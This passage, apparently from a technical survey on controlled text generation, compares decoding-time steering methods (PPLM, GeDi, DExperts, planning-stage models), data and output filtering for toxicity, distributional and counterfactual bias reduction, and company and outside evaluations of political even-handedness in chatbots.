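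In the warmth example, keeping the best of four replies produces 24% curt, 42% friendly and 34% very warm replies. Average warmth rises from 0.40 to 1.10, at a divergence of 0.47. The best possible model with that divergence would average about 1.15, so selection achieves most of the possible gain without training. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts. To reach the divergence of 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their sentiment training, a program would have to choose among about 60,000 drafts for every answer.

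That slow growth also limits the damage from a bad scorer. By the formula, choosing the best of n drafts can make a text at most n times as likely as before. The meaningless string of hearts, which the base model wrote once in 10,000 times, would be selected at most four times in 10,000 with four drafts, and about 10% of the time with a thousand. Reward training with the same scorer could raise its frequency to 22% or more, depending on the penalty.

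### Steering each token

Rejection sampling and best-of-n generate whole drafts and discard most of them. Decoding-time steering changes the token probabilities during generation, so a single draft may be enough. Steering methods differ in how they estimate what text is likely to follow each token.

#### PPLM: following a gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, connected a small classifier to the activations that a language model stores for the text so far. Their method, PPLM, takes three steps for each new token:

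1. The model reads the text so far, and the classifier estimates from the stored activations how likely it is to have the attribute.
2. The program works out which small change to those activations would raise the estimate fastest. This direction is the gradient. It shifts the activations that way and repeats the calculation, 3 to 10 times in all.
3. The model computes new next-token probabilities from the shifted activations, and the program draws a token.

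If H stands for the stored activations and ΔH for the shift, each repetition of the second step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here α sets the size of the step and γ controls how much the program evens out gradients of different lengths. The language model's weights don't change. The classifier can have only about 1,000 parameters per attribute, or a word list can replace it. When given the prompt "The potato" and steered toward negative sentiment, the model wrote that the potato "is a pretty bad idea" and "can even kill you".

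Without safeguards, the shifts soon lead to nonsense that the classifier scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to each update. They also blend the new token probabilities with the original ones, giving the new ones a weight of 0.8 to 0.95.

The repeated updates make PPLM slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured 3.1 seconds per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. A text of 256 tokens would take 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. Its results also vary. In one set of published figures, PPLM reduced the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic from 48% to 17%. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a larger GPT-2 with a retrained classifier, the chance fell only from 52.0% to 51.8%. The settings are a likely cause of the difference, since other researchers also found that PPLM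 needs careful tuning.

#### GeDi: comparing two labels

GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, guides a large model with a small one trained on control codes. For each new token, the small model runs twice, once with the code for the wanted attribute a and once with the code for its opposite, ā. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the attribute for every candidate token at once:

P(a | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(a) · P(x₁, …, xₜ | a) / [P(a) · P(x₁, …, xₜ | a) + P(ā) · P(x₁, …, xₜ | ā)]

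Suppose the text so far favours neither label, and the small model gives "good" a probability of 0.40 after the label "positive" and 0.05 after "negative". The attribute probability for "good" is then 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. If the probabilities for "cold" are 0.05 and 0.30, its attribute probability is 0.14. The program raises these attribute probabilities to a power greater than 1, multiplies them by the large model's probabilities, and drops some of the worst candidates.

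GeDi needs only two passes through a small model to score all 20,000 or more candidate tokens, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to read each candidate separately. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about 50% longer than without steering. Because the small model learned from complete labelled texts, its probabilities also estimate how a text with a given opening will turn out, but this estimate applies to texts like those in its training data, not to the large model's output.

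The comparison also removes what the two labels have in common. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on film reviews, and when it wrote by itself, it tended to turn the opening of a book into a film review. This didn't happen when it was used as a guide, because a word like "cinematic" is about equally likely in positive and negative reviews and so gets a neutral 0.5.

#### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

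DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the ratio between two small models' probabilities instead:

p̃(token) ∝ p(token) · (p⁺(token) / p⁻(token))^α

In DExperts, the expert p⁺ is trained on text with the wanted attribute and the anti-expert p⁻ on text with the opposite attribute. The ratio p⁺/p⁻ has no upper limit, while GeDi's attribute probability can't exceed 1. If the expert's probability is 8 times the anti-expert's for one word and 80 times for another, GeDi's numbers for them are 0.89 and 0.99, which are nearly the same. With α = 2, DExperts multiplies the two words' probabilities by 64 and 6,400. Log-probability and log-odds rewards differ in the same way in training, and in both cases the log-odds version favours extreme texts. To protect fluency, DExperts first discards every token outside the base model's most likely set, so the experts can't bring back an absurd word.

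In Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, DExperts reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 to 13%, with a perplexity of 32. GeDi reduced it to 22%, with a perplexity of 60. Further pretraining on the least toxic 2% of a web collection, a training-time method, reduced it to only 36%. DExperts matched GeDi even when its experts were fine-tuned on only about 650 comments each, which took three minutes on one graphics chip.

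Avoiding one attribute doesn't always produce its opposite. With only a negative anti-expert, 61% of continuations were positive after neutral openings and 4% after negative openings. Adding a positive expert raised these figures to 94% and 36%.

Both methods also work on models that outsiders can't retrain, if the owner reveals enough of the model's token probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which at the time showed the 100 most likely tokens. This reduced the chance of toxic text from 52% to 11%. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists it as a drawback of training that the learned control stays with the trained model. A pair of experts can guide a new model as long as it uses the same tokens as they do.

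#### Using the model as its own expert

A model that follows instructions doesn't need separate experts. The program can run it with the instruction and without it, and use the difference between the two predictions:

p̃(token) ∝ p(token | request) · (p(token | request, instruction) / p(token | request))^α

With α = 1, the method is the same as ordinary prompting. If the instruction "Keep it short" doubles a token's probability, α = 2 quadruples it and α = 0.5 raises it by about 40%, before rescaling. The user can adjust α to control how closely the model follows the instruction, but every token takes two passes through the model.

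*DIAL* (2026) removes the second pass by training a small added network to adjust the model's activations, so that one pass gives nearly the same probabilities as two. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this network has 20.6 million parameters. The model kept 96% to 99% of its normal speed, and the requested concept became steadily stronger as the setting increased. Training used only settings from 0.5 to 2 because the two-pass version's text became less coherent above 2. One network handles many instructions, including new ones, so developers don't have to retrain for each attribute as they usually would.

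#### Planning before the first word

In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) moved steering to a planning stage before the first token. Their model, STAR-LDM, adds this stage to GPT-2 Large. After reading the prompt, the model refines random noise in 50 steps into a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the coming text. A small classifier can shift each step towards an attribute. The model then writes as usual, with the finished plan as an extra prompt.

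STAR-LDM's planning stage directly addresses the problem that tone belongs to the whole text while the model chooses one token at a time. In tests with 1,000 neutral openings per task and ten continuations of each, STAR-LDM combined control and fluency better than DExperts, both for negative sentiment and for reducing toxicity. A separate classifier graded the sentiment, which makes the result more convincing. But the planning stage is part of the model and needed training on about 16 billion tokens, so a developer can't simply attach it to an existing model. Lovelace and colleagues tested control only at the scale of GPT-2 Large, so the method's value for much larger models is still unknown.

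### Filtering the data or filtering the output

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared data filtering, output filtering and PPLM on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. For data filtering, they scored a large collection of web text with Google's Perspective API and trained new models on the less toxic documents. They used three thresholds, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection. Each model took about five days to train on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips.

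The output filter scored up to four drafts with a different toxicity classifier. It returned the first draft that scored below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none did. This combines rejection sampling with best-of-n.

The table gives the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations, according to the Perspective API.

| Treatment | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
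| None | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Data filtering, 85% kept | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Data filtering, 57% kept | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Data filtering, 22% kept | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Output filtering | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Output filtering and data filtering, 22% kept | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Generating four drafts and filtering them with a classifier worked better than discarding 78% of the training data, even though data filtering had the advantage of using the same scorer as the final test. Toxic prompts remained difficult for the output filter, presumably because fewer drafts were acceptable, so all four failed more often. Data filtering makes acceptable drafts more common, so the two methods work well together.

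#### What people thought of the results

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per treatment, deliberately including many that the API had scored as toxic. Average human toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the treatments did reduce toxicity. The raters also found the text about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as before, with differences of at most 4%.

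However, the automatic score became less reliable as toxicity fell. After the strongest treatments, most of the texts that the API rated as very likely toxic seemed harmless to the raters. This is expected of an imperfect classifier, because once toxic texts are rare, false positives make up most of what it flags. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people without making the output less toxic.

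#### Who disappears from the text

The strictest data filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general. The filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with less than a third as many parameters, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50% to 35%.

Data filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the loss on Wikipedia sentences about people, where loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual token. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the women. It also rose more for marginalised ethnic groups than for European Americans, and most for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted sentences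 about them best. The filtered model was also worse at predicting text in African-American English. A model that predicts such text badly will seldom write it, even when the text is friendly.

Output filtering seemed fairer. For a version that picked the best of several drafts, the loss increased by a similar 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues show that this measure can hide severe bias. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, no text's probability can fall by more than the factor ε. The loss per token of a text with n tokens then rises by at most

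−(ln ε) / n

If a filter accepts 1% of texts about women and all other texts, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 per token. This increase looks negligible, even though women have almost disappeared from the output. Checking whether a filter suppresses a group therefore requires counting how many texts about that group it accepts.

### Which attributes each method controlled

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, compared conditional training with weighted decoding, a simple form of steering, on a small chatbot. Weighted decoding gives each candidate word w a score:

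score(w) = log p(w | earlier text) + Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(w)

Each fᵢ measures a feature of the word, such as how rare it is, and wᵢ sets how much that feature counts. Conditional training instead used labels on the training conversations. The two methods succeeded at controlling different attributes.

| Attribute | Conditional training | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | Failed | Worked well |
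| Using specific, rarer words | Narrow range, sensible replies | Wide range, nonsense at the extremes |
| Relating to the partner's last remark | Barely learned | Worked, but strong settings gave lists of related words |
| Asking questions | Worked almost perfectly | Partly worked, with replies such as "Who? When? How?" |

Conditional training failed to control repetition because the training conversations contained too little of it to learn from. Relatedness seems to have been too complicated for the model to learn from labels, since it depends on comparing the reply with the partner's remark. A word score can control either without examples. But when used to limit questions, it can only count question words, so it also discourages harmless remarks such as "I'm learning how to knit".

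To control how often a model asks questions, See and colleagues sorted the training replies into eleven groups, in which 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% were questions, and gave each group a label. The trained model produced questions at about the requested rate, from 1.4% to 97.7%, and placed them appropriately without being told when to use them. A label can thus control a proportion over many replies, which a filter that reads one reply at a time can't do.

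The two methods could also interfere with each other. With repetition control on, the highest question setting produced questions only 80% of the time, because the program blocked repeated word pairs such as "do you" and "what is". The rate rose to 99.5% when See and colleagues had the chatbot complete several candidate replies and penalised those pairs only in the final ranking.

People who chatted with the different versions preferred more control of repetition, specificity and questions. They saw no improvement for relatedness at any setting, although the automatic measure had risen. More closely related replies used rarer words and made less sense to them.

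In *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison for an assistant that has to convey given facts, such as a restaurant's name and city. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2. When asked, the model with conditional training produced first-person or second-person pronouns 99.9% of the time, short replies 96% of the time and long ones 80% of the time. It used more than two adjectives only 20% of the time, again probably for lack of examples, since 95% of the training replies had fewer than two.

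For less concrete styles, they also tested PPLM and a weighted decoding method in which a style classifier scored each candidate word. The table gives the share of replies that the style classifiers accepted.

| Style | Conditional training | PPLM | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 70.0% | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| Positive | 17.5% | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Negative | 7.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Empathetic | 21.5% | 11.0% | 31.0% |

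Tsai and colleagues conclude that conditional training suits styles with characteristic words, such as "please" in formal replies, and that weighted decoding suits more abstract styles. Their human ratings give little support to the second claim. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters scored conditional training 3.48 and weighted decoding 3.42 for positive replies, and 2.78 and 2.86 for negative ones. Weighted decoding did better when style classifiers graded the replies, but most of that lead probably arose because the same classifiers had steered the decoding.

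Raters found the replies from weighted decoding more fluent, but 30% of its positive replies contained invented content, compared with 22.5% for conditional training. It also left out required facts slightly more often. The classifier scored only the candidate word, because scoring the whole text so far gave weaker control. Weighted decoding can make a reply positive just by inserting a favourable word, such as describing any house as "nice".

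### Rewriting a finished text

When a text fails a check, a program can rewrite the part that failed instead of discarding the whole text. Liu and colleagues tried this with DExperts, steering a model that normally reproduces its input. In these examples, the facts changed along with the sentiment. Given "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" and a positive setting, the model returned "A very nice restaurant". With a negative setting, it changed the end of a sentence about cats playing with yarn to "rotten cereal".

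In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) replace one sentence in a longer text to reach a chosen sentiment between −1 and +1. They scored every sentence in a collection with VADER, a fast rule-based sentiment program, and put the score before the sentence as a control code. They then hid 40% of the words and trained a model to restore them from the text on both sides. To change a sentence, they replace its code, blank out all its words and have the model fill in new ones one at a time.

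The new sentence therefore fits its surroundings, but it can preserve only facts that can be inferred from the rest of the text. If only the blanked sentence mentioned cold soup, the complaint disappears.

Masoudian and colleagues also tested other methods on the same task, with models as recent as 2025. The table shows results for short stories. Error is the average distance between the requested and measured sentiment, and accuracy is the share of sentences in the right category (positive, neutral or negative).

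| Model and method | Parameters | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, prompt | 2 billion | 0.56 | 37% |
| Gemma 2, activation steering | 2 billion | 0.56 | 39% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuning on instructions | 2 billion | 0.43 | 49% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuning with sentiment codes | 2 billion | 0.21 | 75% |
| Qwen 3, prompt | 32 billion | 0.32 | 65% |
| OpenAI's open model, prompt | 120 billion | 0.30 | 66% |
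| SenseShift | 0.4 billion | 0.20 | 78% |

The four Gemma rows are the most informative because they all use the same model. Sentiment codes helped much more than ordinary fine-tuning. Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations along a fixed direction, was hardly better than a prompt. The comparison with the large prompted models is less fair, because VADER both labelled the training data and graded the results. The trained models had therefore learned VADER's scale, while the prompted models were given targets such as −0.4 without having been trained on it.

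Human judges saw little difference between the two best methods. Eight people used 100 texts to compare SenseShift with the Gemma model trained on sentiment codes. For sentiment, they preferred SenseShift in 31% of cases and Gemma in 28%, and otherwise judged both or neither satisfactory. SenseShift's advantage is that it does as well with a fifth of the parameters.

Activation steering did better when the request was less precise. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) used it to control the topic and sentiment of news summaries. Steering had more effect than prompting on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but the two were equally effective on larger models. Strong steering also reduced the quality of the text, while prompts barely affected it, so there was little reason to steer a larger model for a broad request. For requests that specify a degree, however, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable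 LLM Generation* found that changing the next-token probabilities directly gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing the desired level into the prompt.

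## Bias as a property of many texts together

Suppose someone asks a model for 1,000 short biographies of invented engineers, and 900 of them are about men. No single biography is biased on its own, so a filter that checks one text at a time passes them all.

A filter could balance the numbers only by rejecting texts that have nothing wrong with them individually. If it accepted every biography of a woman and a random ninth of the biographies of men, about 100 of each would remain. To set that rate, someone would first have to count the men and women in a large sample and decide what share of women to aim for. The service would also discard four drafts for every one it kept.

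### Three meanings of bias

The engineers are a case of unequal representation, because the request left the gender open and the model mostly wrote about men. Researchers measure this by counting who appears in a large sample of texts.

Unequal treatment occurs when a model writes differently about people depending on which group the request names. For example, it might write cheerful continuations about a baker and gloomy ones about an accountant. To test for this, researchers change only the word for the group in the request and compare many outputs for each version.

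Political slant is bias about views rather than people. If a model writes a detailed essay for one side of a debate and a few bullet points for the other, each text may look acceptable until someone compares them.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it might write about as many female engineers as male ones but call only the men brilliant, or describe everyone in the same terms but write about men nine times out of ten.

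### Training towards a chosen share

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked out how to train a model to meet a requirement on its output as a whole. The developer chooses a feature φ(x), such as 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and a target for its average. Many distributions meet a target of one half, including one that repeats the same two biographies forever. Khalifa and colleagues pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, which always has the form

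q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · φ(x))

The number λ is the same for all texts. The method multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by exp(λ), leaves the other probabilities unchanged, and then rescales them all.

If the base model writes about women 10% of the time and the target is 50%, the weight has to be 9. The women's share becomes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which equals the men's 0.9, and dividing both by their sum gives one half each. So λ is ln 9, or about 2.2. In general, to move a group from a share s to a share t, the weight is

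exp(λ) = [t / (1 − t)] / [s / (1 − s)]

After rescaling, each biography of a woman is five times as likely as before, and each biography of a man is five-ninths as likely. As with sentiment control, the change also affects anything linked to the feature. If the base model mentions children mostly when it writes about women, more of the new biographies will mention children. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.51, compared with 2.30 for a model that writes only about women.

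With several features, the exponent becomes λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + ⋯. The λs depend on one another because, for example, raising the share of biographies about scientists lowers the share about athletes. To find the λs, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the base model, weight the texts using a first guess, calculate the weighted averages of the features, and adjust the guess until the averages are close to the targets. The same method handles a requirement on every text, such as "about sports", as a target of 100%.

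Khalifa and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe training on rewards for individual texts as incapable of enforcing a condition on a whole collection. The penalised reward objective has an optimum of the same form, with 1/β in place of λ. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman therefore produces equal shares if β is 0.455. At β = 0.2, 94% of the biographies are of women, and without a penalty all of them are. A developer could use this kind of training to hit a target, but would first have to work out λ.

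The formula for q gives each text a weight but doesn't generate any text. To generate text, the program trains a new model on texts drawn from a "proposal" model, which at first is the base model. Each text counts in proportion to q(x) divided by its probability under the proposal. In the engineering example, a woman's biography at first counts nine times as much as a man's. Once the trained model is closer to q than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal. If it writes about women 30% of the time by then, a woman's biography counts only 2.3 times as much as a man's.

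#### The biography tests

Khalifa and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. The table shows four of their six tests.

| Test | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
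| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Women in sports | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Women in science | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

Every share moved in the right direction, and the model wrote about women five times as often as before, though still in well under half of its texts. Part of the gap in the first test may come from the search for λ rather than the training. Khalifa and colleagues stopped the search once the squared error was below 0.01, which for a single feature allows an error of ten percentage points. If the search approached 50% from below, it could have stopped at 40%, making 40% the training target.

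The larger gaps for science need another explanation, and a likely one is that the original model rarely wrote about female scientists. If women made up 7.4% of the scientists too, only about one in 1,100 of its biographies was about a female scientist, so training had very few examples to give extra weight to.

Targets for separate features also do not control how those features combine. A model could write half its biographies about women and 40% about scientists, but make every scientist a man. To prevent this, the developer has to add a feature for female scientists or restrict the collection to science, as in the last test.

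A filter that checks one text at a time also can't detect repetition. In a test where every text had to be "very positive", Khalifa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a model trained with the penalised reward of Ziegler and colleagues. One sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", made up 4,418 of them. Each copy was positive and fluent. Each sample text that Khalifa and colleagues print from their own method appeared only once.

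These models wrote without a prompt. In a chat, the right share depends on the prompt. A request for a biography of Marie Curie, for example, leaves no choice of gender. Korbak extended the method to models that take an input and tested it on translation, summarisation and programming.

### Changing only the name, country or occupation

A target share can't prevent a model from writing worse things about one group than another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, addressed this by training on pairs of texts that differ in one word. They had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker, and then of the same sentence about an accountant. A sentiment program scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and those about the baker were rated more positive overall.

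To compare two sets of scores, S and S̃, they used the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W = average over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of |P(S > τ) − P(S̃ > τ)|

If every text about bakers scored 0.7 and every text about accountants 0.6, the distance would be 0.1. The measure also detects differences that don't show up in an average. If every text about bakers scored 0.5, while half of those about accountants scored 0 and half scored 1, the averages would be equal but the distance would be 0.5. For GPT-2's texts about bakers and accountants, the distance was 0.13.

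Huang and colleagues trained two models of their own, one on news and one on Wikipedia articles, in three steps:

1. They trained each model in the usual way to predict the next token.
2. They trained a small sentiment classifier to read the model's internal activations.
3. They continued training on texts that mention one of the listed groups. Whenever such a word appeared, the program swapped it for another from the same list and penalised the model for any difference between the two sets of activations.

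The penalty uses the model's activations in place of the texts that would follow, because generating thousands of continuations for every training sentence would take too much computation. One version compares the activations themselves. A milder version compares only what the sentiment classifier extracts from them, so the model can still treat bakers and accountants differently in ways unrelated to sentiment.

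They tested 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, with ten sentence openings for each list and 1,000 continuations of each opening. Both penalties reduced the distances, and stronger penalties usually reduced them further. They used three sentiment classifiers, one of which only counted positive and negative words. That one was less accurate, but it couldn't have learned to associate a country with bad news.

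People also rated a small sample. In their ratings, the distance between designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056 with the milder penalty, and the distance between Libya and Iceland fell from 0.291 to 0.155. With only 50 sentences per opening, two identical groups could easily differ by 0.06 by chance, so 0.056 is about as good a result as this test can show.

Reducing bias also made the continuations less relevant to their openings. The table gives figures for occupations in the news model, where a continuation counts as related if a separate program finds its meaning close enough to the opening.

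| Training | Related to the opening | Mentions the occupation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| Sentiment compared, weakest penalty | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| Sentiment compared, strongest penalty | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |
| All activations compared, weakest penalty | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| All activations compared, strongest penalty | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |

Under a strong penalty, the model largely ignored the occupation. A model that ignores it completely gets a perfect fairness score, with hardly any effect on perplexity. The penalty also discourages accurate differences in sentiment. For example, a good model of news text will describe a country at war in gloomier terms than a country at peace.

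### Balanced data and gender labels

A developer can also make the swap in the training data. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, compared this with two other methods on conversations from a fantasy adventure game. Crowd workers wrote the conversations while playing characters such as a merchant or a farmer's wife. The game had 1.6 times as many male characters as female, and 73% of the gendered words in the conversations were male.

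A model trained on these conversations exaggerated the imbalance. Dinan and colleagues found that where the human reply contained female words and no male ones, 78% of the model's gendered words were male. One of its replies was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

They tried three remedies:

- Word swapping copies each conversation that contains gendered words and exchanges them, so that "grandmother" becomes "grandfather".
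- For new data, workers rewrote characters with the opposite gender and invented others, and further workers wrote 507 conversations for them. Although the instructions asked for diverse characters and warned against stereotypes, the workers invented three times as many men as women. Dinan and colleagues left those men out.
- Gender labels are a form of conditional training. Each reply gets one of four labels, depending on whether it contains female words, male words, both or neither.

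The table shows how many of each model's gendered words were male.

| Training | Human reply has only female words | Human reply has both |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 78% | 80% |
| Word swapping | 56% | 58% |
| New data | 72% | 87% |
| Gender labels | 3% | 46% |
| All three | 7% | 51% |
| *Human replies* | *0%* | *51%* |

The comparison favours the labelled models, which appear far better than the others. For each test conversation, they received the label of the human reply, which indicated the kind of words to use. The other models did not have this information. The 3% and 7% therefore show that the model follows its label, not that it would choose evenly without one.

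Still, a model that follows labels this well makes representation easy to control. A program can draw the label at random before each reply, using probabilities the developer sets outside the model. Changing those probabilities requires no further training.

The new data did little by itself, perhaps because it added only about 6% to the original conversations. It helped more when combined with the other two methods. When the combined model was given the label for no gendered words, human judges found it harder to tell the speaker's gender than with the original model, and they found the conversations just as engaging. An automatic classifier marked 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 13.0% for the people's own replies. However, the list of gendered words lacked "hag" and "wench", both common in the game, so a reply with either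 word could count as neutral.

### When removing toxicity removes people

Training or filtering for an attribute other than bias can still create bias. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, the steering methods PPLM and GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten drafts. They tested the results on harmless tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

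The methods made the models worse at predicting all harmless tweets, but some more than others. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Stronger steering widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at the strongest setting tested. Filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities, so perplexity can't measure its effect.

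Crowd workers also compared continuations from each method with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity. Text quality fell more after openings in African-American English, and the most obvious problem was the change of topic. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more relevant than GPT-2's only half as often for African-American English as for White-Aligned English. The filter was also rated and showed the same pattern.

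Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train all four methods. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Toxic comments also target minorities disproportionately, so the names of minorities are more common in them than in harmless comments. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the word "Muslim" appears in 5% of these but only 0.5% of the rest, then 50 toxic comments and 45 harmless ones contain the word. A classifier trained on these comments may treat the word alone as a sign that a comment is probably toxic, and a filter built on it would then reject the 45 harmless comments too.

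This explains why very different methods did similar damage, and why Welbl and colleagues found that data filtering hurt predictions for some groups more than others. Changing the method doesn't help if the labels stay the same. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation and training methods that cope with biased labels, though they note that existing methods of this kind are far from perfect. A developer could also add a distributional constraint that keeps the share of texts mentioning each group at its original level. That would stop a group from disappearing, but it wouldn't improve what the model writes about it.

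### Training for political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to treat opposing political views alike. Anthropic writes down character traits and rewards answers that fit them. One trait is to give answers that nobody could identify as coming from a conservative or a liberal. Another is to respect traditional values alongside progressive views. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024 and reinforces them with instructions at the start of each conversation in its app.

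The reward applies to one answer at a time, but the test compares two. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair, for example, asks for an essay in favour of Democratic health policy and another in favour of Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both answers were equally thorough and well supported. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

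GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions that the other models had. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect their absence. The choice of grader mattered less. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

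A model can score high on this kind of even-handedness by writing equally forceful essays for both sides, but a user who asks for only one of them still gets a one-sided text. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view more often than any other model in the test, but did so in only 46% of its answers.

OpenAI grades answers individually. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions of each of 100 topics, from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

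- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political emotion
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. The worst scores for the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. All the models showed the most bias in response to charged liberal questions.

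OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. Most questions have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one question in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025), Edwards objects that OpenAI never defines bias and is really trying to stop certain behaviours. The five faults do serve as a working definition, but a narrow one, because a model could avoid all five and still write slightly better essays for one party. Only a comparison like Anthropic's would reveal that difference.

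Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as the year before. In these accounts, neither company compares a model before and after its even-handedness training, so the scores don't show how much the training contributed.

The results of outside tests conflict with the companies' accounts and with each other. In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to several models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in almost all of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok, which its owner markets as more conservative, cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

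Four months later, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported almost the opposite about OpenAI's GPT, which stood out for its mostly neutral and balanced texts. Researchers had six models do 77 writing tasks on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign, about three times each, producing just over 148,000 texts. They classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared the results with the parties' positions. Grok deviated most, on migration, crime and gender.

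The two tests used different questions in different countries, and perhaps different versions of the models, so both results may be right. The Post examined whose arguments an answer contained, while the Swedish researchers compared a model's positions with those of the parties. A model can be in the middle of one country's politics and well to the left in another's.

### Which target is fair?

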